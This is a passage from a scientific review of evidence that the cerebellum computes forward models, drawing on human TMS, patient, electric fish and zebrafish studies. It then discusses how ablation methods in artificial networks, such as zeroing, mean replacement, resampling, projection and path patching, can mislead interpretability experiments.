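The case for the cerebellum began with its wiring. It receives copies of motor commands and signals from the muscles and joints, so it has both inputs a forward model needs, and it sends its output to the brain's motor areas. It can also learn. Purkinje cells, the only output cells of the cerebellar cortex, receive commands and sensory signals through many parallel fibres. Each also receives a climbing fibre from the inferior olive, in the brainstem, and this fibre probably carries an error signal that adjusts the strength of the other connections. Wolpert and colleagues cited simulations in which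 an arm with an inaccurate forward model made tracking errors like those of people with cerebellar damage, but they acknowledged in 1998 that nobody yet had direct evidence.

### Reaching from where the hand used to be

Miall, Christensen and colleagues looked for direct evidence using transcranial magnetic stimulation in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (2007). In this technique, a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses that disturb the brain tissue beneath it.

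Each participant saw a virtual target straight ahead, then lifted the right index finger from a key and moved it slowly to the right. Lifting the finger turned a pair of goggles opaque, hiding both the hand and the target. Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds later, when the finger had usually travelled 10 to 40 cm, a sound signalled the participant to reach for the remembered target, up and to the left, as fast as possible. On a random half of the trials, the coil delivered pulses over the right side of the cerebellum, which serves the right arm. The pulses came 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds after the sound, while the participant was still preparing the reach.

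If the cerebellum normally makes up for the delay in signals from the arm, disrupting it should leave the brain with an old position. For a hand moving at velocity $v$, the error in the estimated position is then

$$\hat{x}(t) - x(t) = -vL$$

where $L$ is the age of the information. The brain should place a hand that is moving right too far to the left, so the reach should veer clockwise, towards the vertical, as seen from behind. The error should reverse for a hand moving left and vanish for a hand that is still.

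The results were close to this. In 32 people whose hands were moving right, the pulses rotated the start of the reach by 5.1 degrees clockwise. In 13 whose hands were moving left, the rotation was 2.8 degrees anticlockwise. In nine who held their hands still above the key, it was 1.7 degrees clockwise, which did not differ significantly from the control conditions. The average of the two moving conditions is about 1.1 degrees clockwise, close to the figure for the still hand. Each moving condition differs from that average by about 4 degrees, clockwise when the hand was moving right and anticlockwise when it was moving left.

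Miall and colleagues then traced each participant's normal path backwards to find the earlier hand position that would account for the faulty aim. When the hand was moving right, this position was on average 4 cm behind the true one, which made the information 138 milliseconds old. For the group moving left, it was 134 milliseconds old. Both delays fall within the estimated time people take to use visual feedback, which ranges from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

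The size and direction of the error matter because magnetic pulses disturb people in many ways. They are loud and uncomfortable, and over the back of the head they make the neck muscles twitch. With the hand moving right, cerebellar pulses shifted the average final error by 1.7 cm. Pulses over the neck, the motor cortex or the parietal cortex, and startling noises, each shifted it by 1.1 to 1.2 cm. A general loss of skill could easily explain the somewhat larger shift from cerebellar pulses, but it would not explain why the error reverses with the direction of movement, nearly disappears when the hand is still, and matches a sensory delay that other researchers had measured in other ways.

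The most worrying side effect was that the pulses startled people into reaching 93 milliseconds early. But startling noises made people reach almost as early without changing the direction of the reach. Starting early should also tend to cause the opposite error, because a participant who had planned the reach from the usual starting point, further to the right, would aim too far to the left.

The experiment is good evidence that the cerebellum helps to compensate for delay, but weaker evidence for a forward model, because the hand was moving steadily. The brain could have extrapolated the hand's current position from its last sensed position and speed, without a copy of the command. One way to test this would be to have participants reverse direction just before the sound. The command would then have changed but the sensed velocity would not yet have, so a mechanism that used only the senses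 would give the wrong position for the hand even without pulses.

### Losing one's place in a list of letters

Sheu, Liang and Desmond (2019), in *Disruption of Cerebellar Prediction in Verbal Working Memory*, adapted the experiment to silent speech. They showed 23 people six letters and then a series of # signs, one every 550 milliseconds, to pace silent rehearsal of the list. On half the trials, they delivered two magnetic pulses shortly before the last sign. Participants then saw a test letter and decided whether it was next in the list.

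If the pulses left the prediction one letter behind, participants should wrongly accept the letter before the correct one and wrongly reject the correct one, but they should reject letters from later in the list as accurately as usual. Cerebellar pulses raised the overall error rate from 13.5 to 23.9 per cent, while pulses over the visual cortex raised it from 12.8 to 16.2 per cent. Compared with pulses over the visual cortex, cerebellar pulses caused significantly more errors on correct letters and no clear increase in errors on later ones.

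The early letters matter most, because a participant who had simply become warier of answering "yes" would also reject more correct letters. On early letters, the difference between the two sites fell short of significance (p = 0.074). The timing is also a problem, because the pulses came more than half a second before the test letter, so the prediction would have had to stay stuck for several times the 138 milliseconds that Miall and colleagues estimated. Miall and colleagues could not tell whether their own pulses had frozen an estimate or had forced the brain to fall back on old sensory signals, and only freezing could easily explain Sheu and colleagues' result. Recalling a memorised list might not need a forward model, since the next letter is already in memory.

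### What patients lose and keep

A magnetic pulse disturbs the cerebellum briefly, whereas a stroke or degenerative disease can damage it permanently. *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* describes the resulting condition, ataxia, in which reaches curve, miss the target and need several corrections. Damage to many parts of the motor system could make someone clumsy, so the abilities that patients keep are more informative than their clumsiness.

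*Energy exchanges at contact events guide sensorimotor integration* reviews a ball-catching experiment in which patients had trouble preparing the right muscle force before the ball arrived but adjusted normally after it hit the hand. When walking conditions changed, patients reacted to the change but did not adjust well in advance. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* describes a similar deficit in standing. Unlike healthy people, patients do not scale their responses beforehand when disturbances to balance come in a predictable order.

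This pattern is evidence against a general loss of skill, but it does not show that a forward model was lost. An inverse model also issues commands in advance, and losing one would leave reactions to the ball or the changed walking conditions largely intact.

*Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* (Popa and Ebner, 2019) discusses a more surprising result, in which cerebellar patients did better than healthy people. Participants moved a cursor to a target, and the experimenters rotated the cursor's path relative to the hand. They then told participants to aim to one side by the right amount to compensate. Healthy people hit the target at once but then got steadily worse, because on top of the deliberate correction, their brains automatically adapted to the mismatch between where the cursor went and where the hand's movement would normally have sent it. Cerebellar patients given the same instructions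 did not get worse in this way, and they showed no after-effect when the rotation ended.

Patients avoided an error that healthy people made, which clumsiness cannot explain. The result suggests that the cerebellum is necessary for learning from sensory prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual feedback. It does not show that the cerebellum computes the expectation, because the cerebellum would be just as necessary if it received prediction errors from somewhere else and used them to adjust the motor command.

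### A learned cancellation signal in electric fish

An expectation is easier to observe directly in mormyrid fish. Besides the senses that use the electric pulses they emit, these fish have a passive sense that detects the faint electric fields of small prey. Each pulse makes the receptors of this passive sense ring for 100 to 200 milliseconds, about as long as the usual gap between pulses, so waiting for the ringing to stop would not help.

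The receptors send their signals to the electrosensory lobe, whose circuitry resembles that of the cerebellum. There, a copy of the pulse command produces a negative image, a pattern of activity roughly opposite to the pulse's sensory effect that cancels it.

In *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli*, Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell (2018) paralysed the fish with a drug to show that it learns this pattern. The brain kept issuing the pulse command three to five times a second, but no pulse followed. The experimenters supplied an artificial pulse instead, which they could deliver just after the command or at times unrelated to it.

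When the artificial pulse always followed the command, the lobe's output cells at first responded strongly to the pulse. This response faded over 10 to 20 minutes, or about 2,500 to 5,000 commands. When the experimenters then turned the pulse off, the command alone produced a negative image of the missing response, although the cells had shown little or no response to the command before the pairing. The same pulse still caused a strong response when it came at times unrelated to the command, so the fading was not simply fatigue.

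A simplified learning rule shows how this could work. Let $s(t)$ be the pulse's effect on an output cell at time $t$ after the command, and let $r_i(t)$ be the activity of granule cell $i$, one of many small cells that respond to the command at different delays. The output cell's activity $V(t)$ is the sum of these inputs, and each connection $w_i$ changes slightly after every command:

$$V(t) = s(t) + \sum_i w_i\, r_i(t), \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta \sum_t r_i(t)\,[\,c - V(t)\,]$$

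Here $\eta$ is a small learning rate. The constant $c$ strengthens every active connection, while the $V(t)$ term weakens connections that are active at the same time as the output cell. If the granule cells cover enough different delays, the changes stop when $V(t) = c$ at every moment. The granule cells then supply $c - s(t)$, which is the pulse's effect with its sign reversed, plus a constant.

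The negative image helps the fish to detect prey. Enikolopov and colleagues added weak electrical signals that resembled prey and measured how reliably each cell's firing revealed them. Detection dropped when the artificial pulses began and recovered as the negative image formed. When the pulses came at times unrelated to the fish's own pulse commands, detection dropped and did not recover. A fish briefly speeds up its pulse commands when it notices something new, and this reaction to the prey-like signals shrank and recovered along with the cells' detection.

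The cells' average response to the prey-like signals stayed the same size throughout, while its variability fell, as expected from subtraction. Turning down all input, as happens in crickets, would have reduced the response to the prey-like signals as well.

Enikolopov and colleagues also tried to block the learning by injecting AP5, a drug that prevents connections from weakening but not from strengthening. In the simplified rule, this removes $V(t)$ and leaves only the constant, so the connections keep strengthening. The output cells began to fire a burst 15 to 20 milliseconds after each command, and pairing no longer produced a negative image. The cells became worse at detecting prey-like signals, and the fish reacted less to those signals. Injections of salt water had no such effect.

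The drug seems to have impaired detection by adding a false signal, although losing a prediction should impair it too. The fish were apparently receiving no artificial pulses during these tests, so there was nothing to cancel. Enikolopov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the loss of the negative image alone, because nobody has found a drug that also stops the strengthening. Uncoupling the pulse from the command is the better test, because it removes the benefit of the prediction without altering the brain.

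The fish's pulse command varies little, but the sensory effect of a pulse also depends on the fish's surroundings and posture, so a single stored pattern can't predict it in every situation. In *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, Wallach and Sawtell studied the sense that uses the fish's own pulses. They found that cancellation still works while the fish swims about, even though the input depends heavily on what is nearby. The prediction must therefore depend on the current state as well as the command, as it does in a forward model.

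Perks and colleagues' wiring map of the lobe, published in *Nature* in September 2026, shows why a single lesion might not remove this prediction. Their paper, *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*, combines the map with a computational model in which predictions form at several sites. Cells that learn quickly are always paired with cells that learn slowly, according to *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. The fast cells are more vulnerable to random noise, and the slow ones provide stability. Destroying only the slow cells might therefore leave a working but less steady prediction.

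Some of the adjustment happens before the command copy reaches the sensory areas. Testosterone lengthens the pulse in some species, and *Developmental and evolutionary changes in sensorimotor integration* (Jarzyna and Carlson, 2026) traced the matching delay in a related inhibitory signal to one small nucleus upstream. A prediction that stays accurate as the body changes therefore does not prove that the predictor has learned.

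### Zebrafish without Purkinje cells

Zebrafish larvae have an optomotor reflex that makes them swim along with a moving scene in short bouts. Markov, Petrucco and colleagues (2021), in *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control*, held larvae by the head in front of a moving pattern and used each larva's tail movements to control the pattern's motion. When they weakened or delayed this feedback, the larva swam for longer within the same bout.

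Earlier researchers had taken this reaction as a sign that the fish compares its feedback with a prediction. Markov and colleagues reproduced it with a simulated controller that makes no predictions. The controller adds up visual motion over time and starts a bout when the total reaches a threshold. A second quantity, "tiredness," builds up during the bout and helps to end it. Weak or late feedback keeps the total high for longer, which prolongs the bout. Real larvae took about 220 milliseconds to react. This delay fits a controller that waits for feedback, but a fish that compared feedback with a prediction would also have to wait for it.

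Markov and colleagues then used larvae genetically modified so that a drug would destroy their Purkinje cells. These larvae still followed the moving pattern and reacted to every kind of altered feedback. They reacted more strongly to delayed feedback than the controls did. This is good evidence that the immediate reaction does not need a prediction from the cerebellum.

Markov and colleagues also delayed the feedback for 210 trials in a row. Over this period, larvae with intact Purkinje cells partly returned to their normal bout length, but larvae without them did not. The researchers concluded that the cerebellum learns an internal model and uses it to recalibrate a controller elsewhere in the brain.

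The evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence for what survived. The shortening of bouts was only just significant in the controls (p = 0.046) and was not significant in the larvae without Purkinje cells, but the difference between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.35). The after-effect that untreated larvae showed when normal feedback returned was not significant in either group. The groups differed more clearly in the strength of the first 220 milliseconds of each bout, which increased less over the experiment in larvae without Purkinje cells. However, in untreated larvae this strength increased whether or not the feedback was delayed, so the increase may not have been a response to the delay.

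An earlier experiment seems to conflict with the finding on rapid changes. *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive Feedback Control* describes work by Ahrens and colleagues in which larvae rapidly adapted their swimming to altered visual feedback, and lesions of the inferior olive prevented the adaptation. If that adaptation included the immediate reaction, the lesions abolished a reaction that survived the loss of Purkinje cells, so they may have done more than remove an error signal.

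More recent experiments show that the loss of Purkinje cells can affect movement directly. In *Lifelong regeneration of cerebellar Purkinje cells after induced cell ablation in zebrafish*, larvae that had lost over 90 per cent of these cells moved their eyes more slowly when following moving stripes. Eight days later, when only 29 per cent of the cells were present, their eye movements were normal again. A lesion that leaves a small fraction of a structure intact may therefore fail to reveal its role.

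The 2025 study *Cerebellar Purkinje cells control posture in larval zebrafish (Danio rerio)* found that larvae without Purkinje cells had an altered posture and coordinated their fins and bodies poorly when climbing. In an earlier version of the paper, the coordination problem appeared at medium and fast speeds but not at slow ones. Sensory delay should matter most in fast movements, so this pattern fits a loss of prediction, but it also fits the loss of a controller that only fast swimming requires.

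### Inverse model, timer or trainer

Good evidence supports an inverse model in one part of the cerebellum. When a monkey's eyes follow a large moving scene, the firing of Purkinje cells in this part closely matches a weighted sum of the eye's position, velocity and acceleration 10 milliseconds later. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a command to the eye muscles should have this form. In arm movements, by contrast, Popa and Ebner report that Purkinje cell firing reflects how the arm moves rather than the forces that move it.

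Miall and colleagues' still-hand condition is the best disruption evidence against an inverse model for reaching. The reach was as fast as in the other conditions and would have needed an inverse model just as much, yet the magnetic pulses hardly changed its direction. However, such pulses affect the motor cortex less when a person is at rest, and the same may be true of the cerebellum. Miall and colleagues reply that the participants were not really at rest, because they were holding the arm up. Markov and colleagues also cite two studies in which people with impaired cerebellar function adjusted their reaches to altered feedback but did not update their estimate of the feedback itself, which is the opposite of what a damaged inverse model should cause.

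Recordings have not separated forward from inverse models as clearly. Tanaka, Ishikawa and Kakei (2019), in *Neural Evidence of the Cerebellum as a State Predictor*, recorded from the cerebellum's input and output cells and found that its present output could predict its future input, which they call a hallmark of a forward model. But the cerebellum sends output to the motor cortex and receives copies of motor commands back. If the cerebellum contained an inverse model that helped produce those commands, its output would also predict its later input.

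Others have proposed that the cerebellum is a timing device. Miall and colleagues made the reach signal unpredictable, so their participants could not have timed it in advance, and a timing fault does not readily explain an error that reverses with the direction of movement. Popa and Ebner describe an imaging experiment by Diedrichsen and colleagues that compared the two accounts more directly. Participants moved an arm and pressed a button with the thumb at a set interval after the movement began. They used an estimate of the arm's state to time presses made during the movement, and relied on elapsed time for presses made afterwards. The cerebellum was selectively active when the task required the state estimate.

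A third possibility is that the cerebellum mainly trains other areas, which then work without it. The zebrafish results fit this well, as does the finding that patients did not drift off target. Miall and colleagues' results do not, because the pulses changed the aim of a reach that began within about a fifth of a second, too soon for training to explain the change. The cerebellum may both train other areas and help control movements directly, or the balance between these roles may differ between a larval fish's swimming and a human reach.

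Separating the two roles in one animal would require stopping the cerebellum from learning without silencing its output. This may now be possible. Duke University School of Medicine's *Hidden circuit helps the brain learn from mistakes* describes a circuit, reported in *Nature* in March 2026, that turns cerebellar learning on and off. If the cerebellum is only a trainer, holding that circuit off should prevent new adaptation, and silencing the output should not immediately impair movements the animal has already mastered. If the cerebellum also supplies predictions during movement, silencing the output should disrupt even those movements at once.

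## How to remove a signal from an artificial network, and what to compare it with

When muscimol silences neurons in a monkey's thalamus, they stop firing, which is a state they often enter anyway. Units in an artificial network may have no such resting state. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to replace the output with some other value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the harm from removing the old value "deletion" and the harm from inserting the new one "spoofing". An experimenter usually wants to measure deletion alone.

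### A unit that is normally at 5

Suppose a unit's activity $h$ averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The next layer subtracts 5, and the result, $h - 5$, is exactly the right answer. If an experimenter sets the unit to zero, the output is −5 for every input, and the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(-5 - (h-5))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[h^2] = 5^2 + 1^2 = 26$$

If the experimenter instead sets the unit to its mean of 5, the output is always 0 and the average squared error is 1. Both replacements remove all the information the unit carried about the input, so that loss accounts for only 1 of the 26. The other 25 arise because the first replacement value is five standard deviations from the unit's mean.

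The table compares five common replacements, where $x$ is the current input, $x'$ is a random other input, and $L$ is the error.

| Method | New activity | What it removes | What it adds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $0$ | The usual level and all variation | A value that may never occur naturally | 26 |
| Dataset mean | $\mathbb{E}[h(x')]$ | All variation | The same average value for every input | 1 |
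| Resampling | $h(x')$ | The link to the current input | Information about a different input | 2 |
| Added noise (standard deviation 3) | $h(x) + \varepsilon$ | Precision, but not all information | Random variation | 9 |
| Optimised constant | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)]$ | All variation | The constant that does the least harm | 1 |

In a network with thresholds, zeroing one unit can also switch on another that is normally off. Suppose a later unit switches on only when $h$ falls below 2, which happens for about one input in 740. Training has had little chance to shape the later unit's effects, but zeroing the first unit switches it on for every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) warn in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that an intervention can activate hidden pathways like this one and still produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted.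 An agent that turns too slowly after an ablation may therefore have lost its prediction, or it may be responding to a value that never occurs in normal running.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Zeroing a unit is fairly safe if its average activity is normally close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zeroing with mean replacement in several language models. In five models where the units' average activity was close to zero, the two methods caused almost the same pattern of damage, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

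Li and Janson measured the problem in a small version of GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 33.0 per cent as much as the mean and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. The constant carries no information about the input either, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods entirely to spoofing.

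The choice of replacement can also decide whether two parts of a network look different. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on attention heads in reasoning models, compared heads that emerged during reasoning training with heads from the base model. Replacing either set's output with its mean lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the researchers relied on zeroing. They claimed only that zeroing shows what happens when the heads are completely off. But if two sets of heads differ only under zeroing, the difference may lie in their average outputs rather than in what they compute about each input.

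Tests of sufficiency are even more sensitive to the choice of replacement, because the experimenter keeps a few components and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the results of removing the chosen components differed by at most seven points across the three replacements tested. When the researchers kept only those components, the model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros elsewhere but in only 3 per cent with resampled values. The higher figure is misleading because most of what the model writes at a given position counts against the word it will predict, and zeroing deletes that opposition too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found a similar problem with a well-known set of GPT-2 components for the "Mary and John" task. The set's discoverers reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance, but other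 methods of ablation could put the figure above 100 per cent or below zero.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

The mean can be a value that a unit never produces, such as 5 for a unit that is at 0 for left turns and 10 for right turns. This is one reason *Causal scrubbing*, an online appendix on testing explanations of networks, prefers resampling, which always supplies a value the component has produced.

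Resampling can still create combinations that never occur. Grant and colleagues prove this geometrically. Suppose the activity of two units always lies within a circle of radius 1, and two inputs produce the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first unit's value from the first input and the second unit's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same thing eventually happens with any shape except a box aligned with the units.

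Resampling also inserts information about the other input, so the choice of input matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Copying activity from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question, while copying it from an Italian translation changes the language but keeps the landmark. For an agent, the best source would be a run from the same state with a different command, because this changes what the predictor receives about the command without changing the state. An experimenter with a simulator can produce this run by resetting the simulator to that state and forcing the different command.

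It is hard to choose how much noise to add. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a language model could still recover the right answer when the noise was slightly weaker than in one influential experiment.

Replacing a signal with a constant has a different weakness. It can hide what the signal does unless the test includes varied commands. Take the agent whose optomotor reflex opposes any turn that its forward model does not predict. If every test turn is to the right at a rate of 10, then both the mean and the best constant for the prediction are 10. Replacing the prediction with that constant leaves every turn normal, so the forward model looks useless. If half the turns are to the left at the same rate, the mean is 0, and replacing the prediction with it reduces the turning rate to 2.

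Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat replacing a signal with zero, its mean or a resampled value as uncalibrated doses of the same disturbance. This is a good reason to vary the strength of an ablation when other parts of the network may compensate for it.

### Deleting a direction

A network may represent a quantity as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units. An experimenter can delete it by projection. If the columns of $V$ are $k$ directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and $\mu$ is the mean activity, then

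$$h' = h - VV^{\mathsf T}(h - \mu)$$

This holds the activity at its mean along those $k$ directions and leaves the rest unchanged, so it removes only what the network represents along them. Leaving out $\mu$ would set the activity along them to zero, which brings back the problem of the unit at 5. The same operation can erase the directions in which a world model represents transitions.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested ways of choosing which directions to delete. They deleted information about grammatical relations from BERT, a language model that predicted the right word 94.12 per cent of the time before the deletion. An older method, which trains one classifier after another and deletes a direction for each, deleted 779 directions and reduced accuracy to 8.74 per cent. Deleting the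 same number of random directions reduced accuracy even further, to 4.67 per cent. The drop under the older method is therefore not strong evidence that BERT needs grammar, because the method destroyed most of the activity.

A newer method compares the average activity for each grammatical category with the average for all the others, so it needed only 41 directions. Deleting them reduced accuracy to 79.49 per cent, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 93.98 per cent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the correct grammatical labels back to the network, a form of rescue, and accuracy rose to 96.75 per cent. This supports their interpretation, but accuracy ended up higher than it was originally, so the labels probably supplied more information than the deletion had removed.

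### Equal dimension is not equal size

The 41 random directions may also have been too mild a control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of a direction that affects how often a model declines to answer, shows why. As a control, the researchers applied the same intervention with random vectors scaled to length 1, which produced no clear systematic change.

Random directions are a fair control when the experimenter pushes activity by a fixed amount, but a weak one when the experimenter deletes all the activity along a direction. In one model, the cosine between a random direction and the real one was typically within 0.02 of zero. The square of 0.02 is 0.0004, so deleting a random direction from activity with that many dimensions removes only about 0.04 per cent of its squared length on average. A direction that the network uses may hold far more. For deletion,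 the experimenter should also test a random disturbance as large as the change that the real deletion made.

A random control needs more than one draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept a few random directions of a network's activity and deleted the rest. With as few as three directions kept, performance could match the original or fall well below it, depending on the draw. Hütten and colleagues used 100 random configurations at each level of damage when they zeroed weights in object detectors.

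An experimenter should also choose in advance some behaviours that the ablation should leave intact. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example. Zeroing five attention heads in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. General ability fell by only 1.0 point either way, and removing five random heads lowered the mathematics score by about 6 points.

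In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that random controls alone would not have been enough. They looked for the components that five language models use for each of six tasks. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the components found for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points under one search method and 5.4 under another. The sets for different tasks overlapped heavily and contained many large blocks that the models seem to need for everything. When they selected individual neurons instead, the differences rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points.

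The reflex is a good behaviour to check after ablating a suspected forward model. An agent that has lost only its prediction should still correct an outside push while standing still. If it can't, the ablation has probably damaged the reflex too.

### Block ablation in MambaVision

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) showed how much a control of equal size can change the interpretation of an ablation. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba blocks, which scan the patches of an image in sequence, with attention blocks, which compare patches with one another.

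Kousar and Zia replaced the output $x$ of one block at a time with its mean $\bar{x}$ and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 images. This replacement adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the activity passing through the network. For the control, they left the block's output in place and added $\Pi\Delta$, the same numbers shuffled among the channels. This disturbance was the same size and entered at the same point, but it no longer matched what the block had computed. A second control kept the numbers in their channels and reversed the signs of about half of them.

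Removing one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, the largest drop for any block, but the shuffled disturbances lowered it by 1.29 points on average. In an ordinary ablation study, without the shuffled comparison, that block would have ranked as the most important in the model. Across all 12 blocks of the smallest model, the real ablations did 0.016 points less damage than the shuffled ones (90 per cent interval from 0.044 less to 0.016 more). Kousar and Zia found only one block whose real removal did significantly more damage than the shuffled disturbances.

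The damage depended heavily on where the disturbance entered. Disturbances of about the same relative size reduced performance by 0.58 points in one attention block and by 0.08 points in one Mamba block. This doesn't show that attention blocks are more sensitive in general, because the Mamba blocks come before them in every stage of MambaVision.

To check that the shuffled control could give a different result from real ablation, Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two classifiers without Mamba blocks. Real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because removing a single MambaVision block does so little damage. As a fraction of total damage, the part that depended on a block's content was similar in the smallest MambaVision (0.20) and Swin-T (0.24), but much larger in DeiT-Small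 (0.91).

The blocks' content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia removed many blocks together. Removing all six attention blocks caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Shuffled disturbances in the same six blocks caused a loss of 7.8 points, even when every block in a stage used the same shuffle so that the disturbances could still reinforce one another.

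If the real and the shuffled damage match, the damage is no evidence of what the block computed, though the block's information may still have been important. In the example of the unit at 5, replacing $h$ with its mean adds $5 - h$ and gives an error of 1, all from lost information. Adding $h - 5$ instead turns the activity into $2h - 5$, which preserves all the information, and the error is again 1.

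Kousar and Zia had one trained copy of each model size, so they could not tell how much their results depend on the random seed used in training. That dependence could be large for forward models. Of the 17 simulated eyes that kept circling when Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi blinded them, only four treated self-generated input much like real input. Lesion studies of two different eyes could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, even if both were thorough, so the experimenter should repeat the lesion in agents trained from several random seeds.

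### Withholding the copy while the command goes through

An efference copy needs a more selective cut than any of these replacements makes by itself, because the same command drives the motors. Write the behaviour as $g(u, f(x,u))$, where $u$ is the command, $f$ is the forward model, and $g$ combines the command with the prediction. Replacing the command everywhere with some other value $\tilde{u}$ gives $g(\tilde{u}, f(x,\tilde{u}))$. Replacing only the copy gives

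$$g(u, f(x, \tilde{u}))$$

Suppose the agent with the optomotor reflex commands a turn of 10. If we set $\tilde{u} = 0$ everywhere, the agent stands still and we learn nothing about prediction. If we set $\tilde{u} = 0$ only in the copy, the agent turns at 2, as it does without a forward model.

*Distributed Recurrent Neural Forward Models with Synaptic Adaptation* (2015) describes a walking robot that would suit this test. Each of its six legs has its own forward model, which receives a copy of the leg's motor signal and predicts when the foot will touch the ground. If the mismatch between the prediction and the foot sensor's signal builds up, the leg searches for a foothold or lifts higher. Cutting only the copy should leave the leg stepping but make it search or lift on flat ground, whereas cutting the motor signal before it branches would stop the leg.

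Bovet's lesion was also a path cut, since the command still reached the wheels. It set the motor-to-flow signal to zero, and the signal was already near zero whenever the robot held a steady speed. The robot's zigzag is therefore unlikely to have come from an unusual replacement value.

Transformers make path cuts harder, because every later component can read what an earlier one writes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced a procedure called path patching:

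1. Run the network on the original input and on a different input, and save the activity from both runs.
2. Run the original input again with the sending component's output taken from the different input. Hold all other attention heads at their original values, and record what the receiving component would get.
3. Run the original input once more, and give the recorded value to the receiving component alone.

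The sender's other outputs stay intact, so any change in behaviour must pass through the receiver.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, found that information often takes more than one path through a network. They studied attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "N" as "Nathan" when the name has appeared before. The current word helps determine what each head attends to. The direct path from that word to the head explained 48.7 per cent of the effect. This rose to 72.6 per cent when they added eight paths that carried the same word through heads in the previous layer.

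If a copied command has parallel paths like these, cutting one may have little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either input is enough, so removing one has no effect. If each of two paths instead supplies half the prediction, cutting one leaves a prediction of 5 and a turning rate of 6, and the copy looks less important than it is. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) handles a similar case by patching two paths at once.

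If an agent always issues the same command in the same state, $u = \pi(x)$, its predictor can also work out the command from the state alone. It can learn to compute $f(x, \pi(x))$ and ignore the copy. Withholding the copy then doesn't change the predictions, even though they are perfect.

The experimenter can expose this route by overriding the agent's choice. Suppose the agent would normally turn right at 10, and the experimenter sends a left turn of 10 to both the motors and the copy. If the predictor uses the copy, it will predict the left turn, and the agent will make that turn normally. If the predictor works from the state, it will still predict a right turn, and the reflex will turn the agent right at 6. Random commands during training would make predictions from the state unreliable, so the network would be more likely to learn to use the copy.

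If cutting a path has no effect, the experimenter should hold the state and the replaced copy fixed, vary the command to the motors, and record the predictor's output before interpreting the result. If the output still follows the command, information about the command is reaching the predictor by another route, and the cut has not yet tested the forward model.

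## Ablation in trained agents, chess networks and language models

When an ablation finds no forward model in a network, either the network has none or the method can't detect one. One way to check the method is to try it first on a network that certainly contains a forward model, such as a world model that lets a robot compare possible actions before choosing one.

### A network trained to predict

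Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, ablated a world model that predicts the encoding of a later camera image from an encoded image and a sequence of actions. Because a motionless background is easy to predict, such a model can score well by representing the scenery in detail and the effects of actions poorly. (Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke's robots had a similar problem when their networks learned to predict no change at the front sensors.) Qiao and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to work out which actions had caused a change in the encoding, so the encoding had to retain the actions' effects.

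For the ablation, the researchers took 100 starting states in a simulated task called TwoRoom and gave the model the same 12 candidate sequences of 25 steps in each. They selected the sequence with the largest predicted change and used the simulator to compare it with the sequence that actually moved the agent farthest. On average, the selected sequence fell short of the best by 6.1 per cent. They then erased the directions along which the predictions for different actions varied most. Erasing five of these directions doubled the shortfall to 12.2 per cent, while erasing five random directions added less than 1.5 percentage points.

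As in other deletions, erasing random directions is a weak control, because five random directions out of 192 contain on average only about 2.6 per cent of a prediction's squared length. A better control was an ordinary world model trained without the second network. Erasing up to five of its leading directions added only about one point to its shortfall, and erasing 20 reduced the shortfall by 4.2 points. Erasing the largest differences between predictions therefore does not necessarily worsen the choice of action. However, the ordinary model started with a shortfall of 15.2 per cent, so it had less accuracy to lose.

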